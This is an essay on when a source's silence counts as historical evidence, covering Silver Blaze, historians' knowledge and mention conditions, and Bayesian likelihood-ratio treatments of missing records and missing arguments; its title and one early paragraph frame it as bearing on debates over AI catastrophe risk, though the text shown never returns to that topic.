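# When a Source's Silence Counts as Evidence: The Historians' Conditions and the Case of Unanswered AI Risk Arguments

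## What it means to argue from a source's silence

To argue from silence is to conclude that something did not happen, or that a source's author did not know of it, because the source does not mention it. Historians often use such arguments but disagree about their worth. In *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus*, Duncan (2012) found that scholarly studies of the argument from silence are extremely rare and that most treat it as a fallacy. He had trouble finding anyone, in any field, who used the phrase with approval.

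People also reason this way about AI risk arguments, which hold that advanced AI may cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction or permanent loss of control. Some treat the lack of good rebuttals from machine learning experts as support for these arguments. Others treat the fact that many experts have not warned of such a catastrophe as evidence against the arguments.

An argument from silence has four parts: a source, an alleged fact, the absence of any mention of that fact, and the inference from that absence. Suppose a parish register lists the burials in a village, and there is a later legend that a famous outlaw lies in the churchyard. The register is the source and the outlaw's burial is the alleged fact. Someone reads the whole register, finds no entry for him, and infers that he isn't buried there. The claim that the register doesn't mention him can itself be false, because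 the reader may have skipped a page, looked under the wrong name, or used a copy with missing pages.

An argument from silence can conclude that an event did not happen, as with the outlaw, or only that the author did not know about it. Duncan's main historical case is of the second, more modest kind. Paul of Tarsus wrote his letters in the 50s and early 60s CE, before the gospel authors wrote. The letters that scholars accept as his contain no parables, no virgin birth, no John the Baptist, no miracles and no trial of Jesus. One can argue from this that Paul knew little about Jesus's life.

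As Duncan points out, that conclusion does not follow from Paul's silence alone, since people can know things they do not write about. The argument also needs the premise that Paul would have mentioned the major events of Jesus's life if he had known of them. Opponents dispute this premise. Perhaps Paul thought the stories were too familiar to repeat, or less important than his own revelation. Duncan replies to the first suggestion by asking why Paul, if he left out what his readers already knew, listed the appearances of the risen Jesus for the Corinthians.

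Even if Paul's silence shows that he did not know of a trial or of John the Baptist, it does not show that there was no trial or no John, because Paul may not have heard. To conclude that an event did not happen, we also need a reason to think that the author would have heard of it if it had. The Victorian critic Walter Cassels took this extra step in an argument that Milstead (2018) sets out premise by premise in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*. Cassels first inferred that Papias, a second-century bishop, did not know the gospels of Luke and John. He then reasoned that a bishop in Papias's position would have known them if they had existed and carried authority, so either they did not exist yet or they were not yet authoritative. A reader could accept the first inference without accepting the second. Historians have made a rule of the two requirements, that the author would have known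 the fact and that he would have recorded it, and much of the dispute over silence is about how strictly to apply that rule.

People also argue from silence to an author's opinions, which is an even looser inference. Duncan notes that neither Aristotle's *Sophistical Refutations* nor Charles Hamblin's modern book *Fallacies* mentions the argument from silence. He infers that the two men very likely did not think it a fallacy, or did not think it worth discussing as one. They may also never have considered the question.

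### The argument from ignorance

An argument from ignorance concludes that a claim is true because nobody has shown it to be false, or false because nobody has shown it to be true. Such an argument can be made even when nobody has looked for evidence. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, considers a drug that no one has ever checked for harmful side effects. He denies that the lack of evidence of side effects is even slight evidence that the drug is harmless. In his other example, someone in a cabin in the snow learns something about whether a bear came by if they go out to look and find no tracks. If they stay in bed, they would see no tracks whether or not a bear had come.

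An argument from silence, by contrast, names a source and claims that the source was well placed to record the fact. Stephens credits the philosopher Douglas Walton with making this sort of claim explicit, as the premise that if the thing were true, I would have evidence of it. With that premise, the reasoning becomes ordinary deduction, because if a claim's truth guarantees evidence for it and there is no evidence, the claim is false. Walton's example, as Duncan reports it, is an FBI investigation that finds no evidence that a certain Mr. X is a communist. The conclusion that he probably is not one depends on how extensive the search was, which the investigators know.

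An argument can be called an argument from silence even when the silence is not evidence. A cookery book that doesn't mention a battle, for example, tells us nothing about whether the battle happened. Several writers also think the argument from ignorance deserves a better reputation. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) holds that the textbook examples are weak inductive arguments, not unsound ones. Hinton (2018) thinks the standard definitions confuse two uses of the term. One is a deductive fallacy, since a lack of evidence against a claim can never prove it. The other is defeasible reasoning, which gives fair support to a conclusion that later information can overturn.

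The missing item can also be an argument, which is closer to the AI dispute. *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against* (Eva and Hartmann, 2017) argues that, under certain conditions, the absence of an argument for a hypothesis is a good argument against it. One of its opening examples is a person who is an atheist because they have met no good argument for the existence of God. As with the bear tracks, the inference depends on those conditions.

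### The dog in "Silver Blaze"

The usual first example is fictional. In Arthur Conan Doyle's *Silver Blaze* (1894), a racehorse vanishes overnight from a stable on Dartmoor, and searchers find its trainer, John Straker, dead on the moor. The police arrest Fitzroy Simpson, a bookmaker who had come to the stable that evening asking for tips. Sherlock Holmes draws the inspector's attention to the curious incident of the dog in the night-time. The inspector objects that the dog did nothing, and Holmes replies that this was the curious incident. He later explains that someone had come in and led out a horse, yet the dog "had not barked enough to arouse the two lads in the loft", so the visitor was someone it knew well. The visitor was Straker himself, who meant to lame the horse for money and died when it kicked him in the head.

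Duncan breaks the reasoning into steps, roughly as follows:

1. If a stranger had been in the stable that night, the dog would have barked.
2. The dog did not bark.
3. So the dog probably met no stranger.
4. So it was probably not a stranger who took the horse.

The dog is the source here, and a stranger's visit is the alleged fact. Duncan observes that the reasoning would be the same if the dog were a night watchman who shouts when he sees an intruder.

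Duncan then lists ways the inference could be wrong. The dog could have been asleep, drugged or quieted with food, or it could have made a first exception for a friendly stranger. It could also have barked a good deal, if the witnesses were inattentive or lying. Holmes rules out none of these before he draws his conclusion. Drugging is a real possibility even within the story, because somebody put powdered opium in the stable-boy's supper that night. The police believed Simpson had done it, and a man who brought opium for the boy could have brought some for the dog.

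The second premise is weaker than it looks. Duncan calls Holmes's reasoning a double-layered silence, because Holmes infers that there was no bark from the fact that nobody mentioned one. In Doyle's text, Holmes has slightly more evidence than that, since the two lads in the loft reported hearing nothing. But Holmes himself describes both of them as sound sleepers, and the third lad, who was on guard, was in a drugged stupor. Holmes can therefore conclude only that the dog did not make enough noise to wake two sound sleepers, and he puts it that way himself when he explains the case.

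The first premise has no support. In Holmes's account, Simpson stops the maid within thirty yards of the stable and then leans in at the window to talk to the boy. Simpson is a stranger, yet Holmes mentions no bark before the boy runs to unloose the dog. Perhaps it barked and Holmes left that out, but a reader could still use the omission to argue from silence against him.

Duncan argues that nobody in the story objects because Holmes has authority. Watson and the inspector accept that he knows which canine silences matter, and Duncan concludes that any argument from silence depends heavily on the arguer's standing as an expert and on the audience's willingness to grant it. He even writes the words "in my professional opinion" into the argument. This seems right as a description of how people come to accept such arguments, but it is less convincing as an account of what makes one good, since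 Holmes's reputation has no effect on whether the dog barks at strangers. An expert's judgment is useful here because he may know how such dogs usually behave, in which case that knowledge is the evidence.

Duncan is more convincing when he calls the silence a stepping-stone. It does not single out Straker, because the dog presumably knew everyone who worked at the stable. Holmes had already narrowed the suspects to Straker and his wife, reasoning that only a curry would hide the taste of opium and that only they could have chosen curry for supper. The dog's silence was consistent with this and led him to look for a motive, which he found in a dressmaker's bill among Straker's papers.

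### How far a silence moves the odds

None of Duncan's gaps shows that the dog's silence was worthless. They show that it was worth less than Holmes supposed, and Bayes' rule gives a way to say how much less. The rule tells a person how to revise a probability on learning something new, and it is easiest to use with odds. Odds compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false, so a probability of 75% is odds of 3 to 1. Write $H$ for the alleged fact, $\neg H$ for its being false, and $S$ for the silence. A term such as $P(S \mid H)$ is the probability of the silence on the assumption that the alleged fact is true. The rule is then

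$$\frac{P(\neg H \mid S)}{P(H \mid S)} = \frac{P(S \mid \neg H)}{P(S \mid H)} \times \frac{P(\neg H)}{P(H)}$$

The fraction on the far right is the odds against the alleged fact before considering the silence, and the left side is the odds against it afterwards. The middle fraction, the likelihood ratio of silence, is how many times more probable the silence is if the alleged fact is false than if it is true. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and the further the ratio rises above 1, the more strongly the silence counts as evidence against the alleged fact.

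Suppose, with invented numbers, that the police begin at 3 to 1 in favour of a stranger, and that the dog barks nine times in ten when a stranger comes in and one time in ten when someone it knows does. If the lads hear every bark, a silent night has a probability of 0.1 with a stranger and 0.9 without one, which gives a likelihood ratio of 9 against a stranger. The odds against a stranger were 1 to 3 and become 9 to 3, or 3 to 1. The police's confidence that it was a stranger should therefore fall from 75% to 25%.

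If the lads sleep through half of all barking, the chance that they hear a bark falls to 0.45 with a stranger and 0.05 without one, so the chance that they report nothing rises to 0.55 and 0.95. The ratio is now 0.95 divided by 0.55, or about 1.7. The odds against a stranger are then about 1.7 to 3, and the police should still think a stranger more likely than not, at about 63%. The argument from silence is much weaker than before because the lads miss half the barking, even though the dog is just as good a guard.

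Duncan's other gaps work in much the same way. A drugged dog, a sleeping dog and a dog with a bone are all quiet whether or not a stranger comes, so each possibility moves the ratio towards 1. Stephens describes the extreme case, in which a friend at the cabin always covers up bear tracks. The snow is then equally smooth with or without a bear, so the ratio is exactly 1 and anyone who knows about the friend can infer nothing from the missing tracks.

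The absence of a sign can also be weak evidence even when its presence would be strong evidence. Suppose a stranger would drop a glove in the stable one time in ten, and nobody else would ever leave one there. Finding a glove would prove that a stranger had been there. The probability of finding none is 0.9 if a stranger came and 1 if not, a ratio of about 1.1, which barely changes the odds. Read the Sequences, a website of essays on reasoning, makes the same point about gaps in the fossil record. When a cause seldom leaves a trace, the lack of one is evidence against it, but very weak evidence.

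Duncan objects that the rule cannot produce numbers unless someone first puts numbers in, and Stephens agrees that his own analysis shows which way belief should move but not how far. Nobody has counted how often that dog barked at strangers, and historians rarely have comparable counts for their chroniclers. The numbers above are made up, and different ones would give a different answer. But anyone who argues from the dog's silence already assumes that a quiet night was much less likely with a stranger in the stable than without one, and writing down the ratio at least lets other people dispute that assumption.

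## The strict view: the author must have known and must have been expected to mention it

Manuals of historical method set conditions that a silence must meet before a historian may conclude anything from it, mostly without using such numbers. Almost every version of these conditions requires that the author would have known the fact (the knowledge condition) and would have recorded it (the mention condition).

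In 1898, the Sorbonne historians Langlois and Seignobos explained why the argument from silence needs conditions. Their *Introduction to the Study of History* traces the argument to an everyday feeling: "If it were true, we should have heard of it." That feeling rests on the assumption that if an event had happened, some existing document would mention it. The assumption would be safe only if people had observed and recorded every fact and every record had survived. But most events go unrecorded and most documents have been lost, so they judged the argument invalid in most cases.

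Langlois and Seignobos first considered lost documents. If a record of the fact may once have existed, its absence today proves nothing, which makes the argument from silence much less useful for ancient history than for the nineteenth century. Some scholars tried to avoid this problem by assuming that the lost documents held nothing interesting, but Langlois and Seignobos replied that manuscripts survive or perish by accident. The survival condition is the requirement that a record would have survived to reach us.

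Many facts are also never written down, as people who collect reports of earthquakes, rabies or stranded whales soon learn. Authorities keep other facts out of the record, such as the secret acts of governments and the complaints of the poor. A historian who finds no peasant complaints in the archives may wrongly infer that nobody was suffering, a mistake the two authors blamed for the belief in the "good old times".

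They accepted a particular document's silence as evidence only when the fact would naturally appear in it. They allowed two kinds of case. In one, the author meant to record every fact of a certain class and must have known them all. Their examples are Tacitus, who tried to list the peoples of Germany, and the *Notitia dignitatum*, a late Roman register that mentions all the provinces of the Empire. They held that a province missing from the register did not exist at the time.

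In the other kind of case, the fact would have struck the author so forcibly that his account was bound to show it, even though he was not making a list. Gregory of Tours, writing in the sixth century, described the lives of the Frankish kings. Langlois and Seignobos argued that he could not have done so without mentioning regular assemblies of the people, if the Franks had held them. This is harder to judge than a gap in a list. A contemporary might find regular assemblies too ordinary to explain, so the argument works only if they would have come up in Gregory's stories anyway, whenever a king had to consult or obey one.

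### The quarrel over Launoy, and Garraghan's conditions

Restricting the argument to one well-placed document also means that only that document has to survive. If Gregory's history is complete and he was bound to mention the assemblies, it doesn't matter how many other Frankish writings have been lost.

Scholars had quarrelled about this in the seventeenth century. Jean Mabillon, a Benedictine expert on medieval charters, held that nobody could argue from silence without having every work by every writer of the period to hand. At the other extreme, Jean de Launoy, a Paris theologian who attacked many legends of the saints, thought that about two centuries of silence from every writer was enough to prove an alleged fact false.

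The Catholic Encyclopedia's *Historical Criticism* (1908) argues that both men were wrong. The silence of a single work can support a sound argument if its author must have known the fact and would have mentioned it there. But two centuries of writers may all be silent because none of their subjects called for mentioning it. The article does accept Launoy's kind of argument for a period that several historians had described with care, if the fact was so public that they could not all have missed it or left it out.

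When no doubt remains about either condition, the article treats an author's silence as equal to a formal denial. It compares him to honourable witnesses who would have known of an alleged event and who testify in court that they know nothing of it. But a witness's answer tells the court what he knows because someone has asked him about the event. Nobody asked the chronicler, so his silence shows what he knew only if the mention condition is met.

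Garraghan (1946), in *A Guide to Historical Method*, sets the same two conditions but requires that the writer would certainly have known of the fact and would certainly have mentioned it. When both hold, he says, the argument proves its point with "moral certainty", a term philosophers use for confidence that rests on how people normally behave and is strong enough to act on, though it falls short of logical proof. In a passage reprinted in Scriptural Mormonism's *Gilbert J. Garraghan on the Argument from Silence* (2024), he also explains what each condition presupposes. For the knowledge condition, the fact must have been fairly important, easy to learn and brought to the writer's notice. For the mention condition, leaving the fact out must have threatened the writer with some harm, for instance to his reputation, family, party or church.

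That last requirement is surprisingly strict. It makes sense for a writer defending a cause, who would hardly leave out a fact that his side needed. But Tacitus was compiling a list of German tribes, so he had a reason to include each one even though he would have suffered nothing for omitting it. Taken literally, Garraghan's presupposition therefore excludes the case in which Langlois and Seignobos thought an argument from silence was safest.

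Garraghan warns that the knowledge condition is easy to grant too quickly. Augustine became a bishop in North Africa without knowing that a canon of the Council of Nicaea, held some seventy years before, forbade the arrangement under which he took office, though modern readers expect important news to reach every educated person. Garraghan's other example is the massacre of infants in Bethlehem, which the first-century historian Josephus never mentions. Josephus may not have heard of it, or he may have thought it too small a crime to record among Herod's others. The knowledge condition fails under the first explanation and the mention condition fails under the second, and a defender of the story needs only one explanation to be true.

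### Later versions and Lange's three conditions

In *From Reliable Sources* (2001), Martha Howell and Walter Prevenier keep the knowledge condition, so the author must have been in a position to have the information. Their mention condition is that the author must claim to give a complete account. Even when both conditions are met, they treat silence as only presumptive evidence, which stands until something better contradicts it. Their reason is that authors observe all kinds of events and record the ones that seem important to them. A historian can at least point to a claim of completeness in the text, whereas Garraghan's test requires knowledge of the author's interests.

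Brooks (2017), in *Arguments From Silence*, lists a dozen reasons why a thing might go unmentioned in a text or be missing from a tomb. It may be too familiar, socially embarrassing, known only to an inner circle or beside the point. For example, elite Chinese graves contain no tiger bones, which shows only that tigers had no part in the burial ritual. The thing may also be in the text, under a name or in an allusion that modern readers don't recognise.

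The philosopher John Lange drew on the manuals, and on Garraghan's above all, for his article "The Argument from Silence" (1966). Duncan reports the three conditions that Lange arrived at for an alleged event:

1. A document, or something that does the same job, still exists and does not mention the event.
2. Its author intended to list exhaustively every event of the class to which this one would belong.
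3. The event is such that, if it had occurred, the author could not have overlooked it.

The table sets these requirements beside the others. Each blocks a different mistake.

| Requirement | Who states it | Error it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| The document still exists and does not mention the fact | Lange | Treating a missing page or an unrecognised allusion as an omission |
| No other document that recorded the fact has perished | Langlois and Seignobos | Taking a lost record for one that nobody wrote |
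| The author would have known the fact | All of them | Taking the author's ignorance for proof that nothing happened |
| The author meant, or claimed, to cover every fact of that kind | Langlois and Seignobos; Lange; Howell and Prevenier | Taking an author's selection for a full list |
| The fact would have struck the author so forcibly that his account would show it | Langlois and Seignobos, where there is no list | Expecting a passing mention of something the author thought minor |
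| Leaving the fact out would have harmed the author | Garraghan | Taking discretion or suppression for proof that nothing happened |

These writers agree about the knowledge condition, and nearly all their differences concern what makes a mention expected. Which standard is used can decide whether an argument from silence succeeds. Paul of Tarsus never set out to list the events of Jesus's life, so the argument from silence in his letters fails Lange's second condition. Anyone defending that argument has to say that a trial or a virgin birth would have struck Paul so forcibly that it would have shown in his letters, as the assemblies would have shown in Gregory's history.

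### Whether the inference is valid

Lange asked whether historians could put the argument into a valid deductive form, as Milstead recounts. An argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. Write $E$ for the claim that the event happened, $K$ for the claim that the author knew of it, and $M$ for the claim that the document mentions it. With both conditions certain, the argument runs:

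1. If $E$, then $K$.
2. If $K$, then $M$.
3. Not $M$.
4. Therefore, not $E$.

This argument is valid by modus tollens, the rule that "if P, then Q" and "not Q" together imply "not P". Premises 2 and 3 imply that the author did not know, and premise 1 then implies that the event did not happen.

Lange's three conditions do not quite supply these premises. An official who knows every province and intends to list them all may still skip one, or a later copyist may leave it out. To make the argument strictly valid, we have to add that the author carried out his intention and that our copy is faithful. Both assumptions are usually reasonable, but neither is certain.

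The argument from silence is less secure when the author would only probably have mentioned the event. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chronicle mentions nine in ten of a king's battles and never makes one up, and that it doesn't mention a particular battle. If the other evidence left us at even odds that the battle happened, the silence divides those odds by ten, and the probability falls from 50% to about 9%. But if inscriptions, coins and a mass grave had already made us 99% sure of the battle, the odds fall from 99 to 1 to 9.9 to 1, and we should still be about 91% sure.

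In both cases the premises are that the chronicle would probably have mentioned the battle and that it does not. Yet the conclusion that the battle probably did not happen is right in the first case and wrong in the second. A valid form of argument cannot lead from true premises to a false conclusion, so adding "probably" to modus tollens makes it invalid.

A historian might keep the strict premise but doubt whether the chronicle meets it. He might be 90% sure that it lists every battle, and hold that if it does, its silence proves this battle never happened. But the silence is also evidence that the chronicle is incomplete. Suppose a complete chronicle would include the battle if it happened, and an incomplete one would leave it out. If he was already 99% sure that the battle took place, finding no mention of it should cut his confidence that the chronicle is complete from 90% to about 8%.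 Historians routinely reason this way when an author omits a well-attested fact. They keep the fact and ask why he left it out.

An argument from silence therefore needs a theory of probability when its conditions are merely likely. Catholic Answers' *Countering Arguments from Silence* likewise says that someone who is not fully sure the author would have mentioned the fact can offer at best a probabilistic argument. Lange wanted a historian and "some probability logician" to work out guidelines together, though he gave none himself. He also saw a difficulty that the invented chronicle does not show, which is that an alleged event may be the only one of its kind. There may then be no similar events from which to count how often an author would have heard of it. He thought historians would have to keep relying on hunches. The philosopher Timothy McGrew later proposed splitting the hunch into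 three probabilities: that the author would have noticed the event, that the author would have recorded it, and that the record would have survived.

### Cicero on Cato, and the two Talmuds

Scholars have still called some silences convincing. Cicero's *Brutus*, a history of Roman oratory written as a dialogue in 46 BCE, mentions no work on the art of speaking by Cato the Elder, who had died about a century earlier. W. Martin Bloomer discusses this silence in *The School of Rome* (2011). It counts as evidence because Cato is so central to Cicero's history that Cicero would probably have cited such a work if he could.

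The case fits the conditions well. Cicero's book survives. He says he had found and read more than 150 of Cato's speeches, so he was likely to know of a treatise by Cato, and a history of oratory is a natural place to mention one.

But Quintilian, a teacher of rhetoric writing about 140 years after Cicero, names Cato as the first Roman he knows of who wrote anything on the subject. The Catholic Encyclopedia article argues that a careful and well-placed author's silence can outweigh a less reliable author's assertion, though some scholars hold that explicit testimony always outweighs silence. Cicero and Quintilian may not conflict, because Cato could have given some advice about speaking in a book on other matters, which Quintilian counted and Cicero did not think worth mentioning. Cicero would have found it hard to pass over a substantial treatise but could easily have left out a few pages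 of advice, so his silence is good evidence only against the treatise.

Another of Cicero's silences is much weaker evidence. His speech defending a young politician named Caelius in court in 56 BCE does not mention that Caelius had held the office of quaestor. Cicero could hardly have been ignorant of his own client's career, but Michael Alexander, who has studied the prosecutions of the period, thinks that several things may have kept Cicero from mentioning the office. An advocate picks out whatever helps his client, whereas the *Brutus* is a survey. A historian therefore has to test the mention condition for the particular work rather than rely on the author's general habits.

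The other case concerns two compilations of rabbinic law and discussion, the Jerusalem Talmud and the Babylonian Talmud. The editors of each Talmud mention the other community but never mention having the other's Talmud. Louis Jacobs, in *A Concise Companion to the Jewish Religion* (1999), finds it inconceivable that editors who had it would not have said so, and calls this argument from silence very convincing. Most scholars agree that the two works were independent.

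This argument is easier to make than most because it only has to establish the mention condition. The alleged fact is that the editors possessed a text, and people who possess a text know that it exists, so the knowledge condition is already met. The editors' references to the other community support the mention condition, because they show an interest in what the rabbis there taught.

Only the Babylonian Talmud's silence can support the argument, however. Scholars usually date the Jerusalem Talmud to around 400 CE and the Babylonian to a century or more later, so the Jerusalem editors could not have used the Babylonian. "Inconceivable" also seems too strong. Alyssa Gray's *A Talmud in Exile* (2005) argues, from parallels between the two versions of one tractate, that the Babylonian editors knew and used the Jerusalem version. If she is right, they used it without naming it. That is quite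 possible, since they were used to crediting teachings to individual rabbis and may have seen no need to name the collection in which they found them.

### Whether any real source meets the conditions

One objection to the strict view is that real sources almost never satisfy it. Catholic Answers, a Catholic apologetics organisation, says anyone arguing from silence must show that the author knew of the thing, wanted to mention it and had nothing to deter him, and that the relevant part of his writings survives. It adds that showing all this is often impossible.

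Even the model examples have gaps. Langlois and Seignobos say that an author like Tacitus must have known every people of Germany, but Tacitus ends his book with fantastical reports about the remotest tribes, which he says he cannot verify. His silence may be nearly conclusive evidence that a people did not exist near the Rhine, but it is weak evidence for the remotest regions, and where to draw the line is a matter of judgment.

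Defenders of the strict view can reply that a silence that fails the test may still have some value. Langlois and Seignobos were deciding what a historian may present as established. They wrote that if reasoning leaves the least doubt, the point must remain a conjecture, clearly separated from the settled results. On this reading, a historian may still publish a doubtful argument from silence if he labels it a conjecture.

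That reply saves the rule as a standard for honest reporting, but it doesn't help a historian choose between conjectures, some of which are far better than others. Langlois and Seignobos admit something like this later in the same chapter, where they say several presumptions supporting the same conclusion confirm one another and can lead to certainty. Combining presumptions could not have that effect if each had no weight until it was certain.

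Insisting on certainty also has serious drawbacks. Lange refused to require that every argument from silence be conclusive because, as Duncan explains, that would throw out many historical arguments that people generally find reasonable. Brooks argues that if a thing did not exist at a certain time and place, the silence of the record is the only evidence its non-existence could have left. A historian who accepted only conclusive silences could rarely say that a custom was absent or a legend false, yet Garraghan himself credits the argument from silence with settling many long-standing questions about legends and the authorship of texts.

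The objection therefore defeats the demand for certainty but not the conditions. A historian still has to find out whether a silent author knew of the matter and could be expected to mention it. The Catholic Encyclopedia article already treats both conditions as matters of degree, with the argument growing stronger as they become more certain. A silence that partly meets them is still some evidence, and the historian has to estimate how much.

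## The graded view: silence shifts the odds by some amount

Some writers make that estimate with probability theory. On their graded view, a silence counts against an alleged fact whenever the silence would be less likely if the fact were true than if it were false. A historian asks how close the source comes to meeting the knowledge and mention conditions and lowers his confidence in the fact by a corresponding amount, without first having to decide whether the source meets them.

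### Why a missing mention must count for something

Suppose a historian is about to read a chronicle, and that finding a certain battle in it would make him more confident that the battle took place. Then finding no mention has to make him less confident. To see why, write $H$ for the alleged fact, $M$ for a mention of it in the chronicle and $S$ for silence, so that exactly one of $M$ and $S$ will turn out to be true. The laws of probability require that

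$$P(H) = P(M)\,P(H \mid M) + P(S)\,P(H \mid S)$$

His present confidence is an average of the confidence he would have after finding a mention and after finding none, weighted by how likely he thinks each outcome is. If he thinks both outcomes are possible, the average lies between the two. So if a mention would raise his confidence, silence must lower it. He cannot consistently plan to treat a mention as evidence for the battle and silence as no evidence either way.

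The same equation fixes the size of the drop. Since $P(M)$ and $P(S)$ add up to 1, it rearranges to

$$P(H) - P(H \mid S) = \frac{P(M)}{P(S)} \times \bigl[P(H \mid M) - P(H)\bigr]$$

Silence lowers a historian's confidence by the amount a mention would have raised it, multiplied by the odds of finding a mention. If a mention was very unlikely anyway, the drop is tiny. Suppose the historian is 50% sure that a minor nobleman once visited a town, and that the town's annals record one in twenty such visits and contain no false reports of them. He then has a 2.5% chance of finding a mention. A mention would raise his confidence by 50 points, to certainty. Silence lowers it by about 1.3 points, to 48.7%, which is too small a change to notice in practice.

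Stephens argues that the popular motto "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false whenever three assumptions hold. The person looking for evidence must not already be certain of the hypothesis, the evidence must be more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, and the person must take into account everything else they know, such as a friend's habit of covering up bear tracks. Looking for evidence and failing to find it then lowers the probability of the hypothesis, however probable it was to begin with. Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, used the motto in 2002 about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, and the astronomer Carl Sagan used it about intelligent life on other planets.

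The second assumption fails for someone who never looks, like the person who stays in bed at the cabin. A partial search falls between that case and a full search. Suppose a chronicle would mention a battle with probability 0.8 if it had happened, and would never invent one. A historian who reads the whole chronicle and finds no mention has a ratio of 5 against the battle. If he reads only half the pages, chosen at random, his chance of finding a mention drops to 0.4 and the ratio to about 1.7, so he should report which pages he read.

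Stephens suggests that the motto seems sensible partly because some people use it to mean only that a lack of evidence cannot prove a claim false, which is correct. He also thinks that part of its appeal comes from statistics. A drug trial may find no significant difference between a drug and a placebo because it was too small to detect one. Statisticians call the chance that a trial would detect a real effect its power, and a trial with low power is like the annals that record one visit in twenty. The motto is good advice when taken as a warning against reading much into a weak search.

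Stephens adds that even a real drop in probability doesn't settle what to believe, since there may be plenty of other evidence. Secular Frontier's *The Argument from Silence, Part 1*, a blog post on the Bayesian reading of silence, rightly treats silence as favouring whichever hypothesis makes it more probable, to be judged case by case. But it wrongly concludes that a hypothesis is probably false if silence is less probable on it than on its rival, provided that it did not start out *much* more probable than the rival and other evidence is equal. Suppose the hypothesis starts at 55% and the rival at 45%, and silence is 1.1 times as probable on the rival. The hypothesis falls only to about 53%, so it is still more likely true than false.

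### McGrew's three probabilities

If the source never invents events, the strength of its silence depends entirely on $P(M \mid H)$, the probability that we would have a mention if the event had happened. That is hard to guess in one go. In 2014 Timothy McGrew broke it into three questions, which Milstead sets out:

1. If the event happened, how probable is it that the author noticed it?
2. If he noticed it, how probable is it that he recorded it?
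3. If he recorded it, how probable is it that the record survived and that historians today know of it?

Write $N$ for noticing, $R$ for recording and $L$ for the record's lasting and being known. Then

$$P(M \mid H) \;\ge\; P(N \mid H) \times P(R \mid H, N) \times P(L \mid H, N, R)$$

To see why the probabilities multiply, suppose there are a hundred events of the same kind and each probability is 0.9. The author notices 90 of the events and records 81 of those, and about 73 of the records reach us. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. The recording probability, for instance, is for an author who has already noticed the event, perhaps because he cared about such things.

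The product on the right-hand side is a minimum, because a mention can also reach us by another route, such as a second writer. If $M$ means a mention in one particular document, there is hardly any other route, so the product is nearly exact. If $M$ means a mention anywhere, the true probability may be much higher than the product for one author, which would make silence across all sources stronger evidence.

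The probability of noticing is a graded version of the knowledge condition, and the probability of recording is a graded version of the mention condition. The manuals mostly did not state a condition for survival. Langlois and Seignobos discussed survival, but it is missing from Garraghan's two conditions and from the three that Lange drew from the manuals, as Duncan lists them. The survival condition is unnecessary when the argument concerns one complete document, but it is needed to argue that *no* source mentions an event.

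McGrew's calculations start from even odds and treat silence as certain if the event did not happen. With all three probabilities at 0.9, the chance of a surviving mention if the event happened is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.729, which leaves a 0.271 chance of silence. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.271, or about 3.7, so the probability that the event did not happen rises from 0.5 to 0.79. With all three at 0.67, it rises only to 0.59. The table adds three more cases calculated the same way.

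| Each of the three probabilities | Chance of a surviving mention if the event happened | Likelihood ratio of silence | Probability that the event did not happen, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 34 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 3.7 | 0.79 |
| 0.8 | 0.51 | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| 0.67 | 0.30 | 1.4 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 1.1 | 0.53 |

Three steps that are each 80% likely leave about a 50% chance of a surviving mention. A historian who approves the steps one at a time can easily miss this, because most people would call an argument good if each of its steps were 80% likely.

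Treating silence as certain if the event never happened simplifies slightly, since chroniclers sometimes record events that never took place. If they recorded one in ten such non-events, the 0.79 would fall to about 0.77. Milstead thinks it fair, given the nature of historical writing, to keep the probability of silence about a non-event close to 1.

### No upper limit, but usually little force

A silence can be overwhelming evidence that an event did not happen. If silence is certain when the event did not happen, the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by $1 - P(M \mid H)$, which grows without limit as the chance of a mention given the event approaches 1. The ratio is 100 when that chance is 0.99, and 1,000 when it is 0.999. If no newspaper printed in London this week reports that a meteorite destroyed St Paul's Cathedral on Monday, readers can conclude without checking that the cathedral is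 still there.

McGrew nonetheless expected the argument to have very little force for historical texts. Wallach (2019) reports McGrew's view in *Inference from absence* and explains that an event may go unmentioned in the surviving documents for many reasons, so the chance of a mention is typically small.

If an event, had it happened, was less likely than not to be mentioned, the likelihood ratio is below 2. Starting from even odds, silence then leaves the probability that the event did not happen below two-thirds. For silence to raise that probability to 95%, the chance of a mention must be about 0.95, so each of the three probabilities must be about 0.98. Few historians would claim to know an ancient author's habits well enough to justify probabilities that high.

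One weak step is also enough to ruin the argument, because the product can never be larger than its smallest factor. Milstead cites an estimate that about 2.5% of ancient Greek documents have survived. If a writer was certain to notice and record an event, but the document had only that chance of reaching us, then the lack of a record raises the probability that the event did not happen from 50% to 50.6%. The 2.5% estimate is too low for a famous author whose works scribes copied for centuries, but not for a private letter.

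Modern readers will also usually overestimate the probability of recording if they judge by what they themselves would have written down. In a passage that Scriptural Mormonism (2024) reprints, Garraghan warns that ancient and medieval authors had their own ideas of what was important and could easily omit things that seem to us well worth recording. He adds that historians have sometimes kept silent about facts that they must have known and that were directly relevant to their story.

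Wallach finds that several separate probabilistic studies of missing evidence agree that absence is some evidence, but usually very weak evidence. He gives a likelihood ratio of 1.1 for a typical missing fossil. He thinks archaeology is often an exception, and he calculates a ratio of about 5 for a well-run excavation.

### When the missing thing is an argument

McGrew's three questions are about records of events. Eva and Hartmann apply similar reasoning to missing arguments, as when someone doubts a claim because they have never seen a good argument for it. This case is harder to analyse because a true claim does not cause arguments for itself as directly as a battle causes people to write about it.

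They adapt a model from Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*. That model concerns scientists who have tried hard to find an alternative to a theory and failed. Their failure suggests that few alternatives exist, and if few exist then the theory is more likely to be true. Eva and Hartmann turn this round. Let $H$ be the claim, let $F$ be the fact that I have not yet found a good argument for it, and let $Y$ be the number of good arguments for it that exist, whether or not anyone has found them. They assume four things:

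1. I am not certain how many good arguments exist.
2. The more good arguments exist, the more probable $H$ is, or at least it is no less probable.
3. The more good arguments exist, the less likely I am to have found none, or at least I am no more likely to have found none.
4. If I knew how many good arguments exist, my failure to find one would tell me nothing further about $H$.

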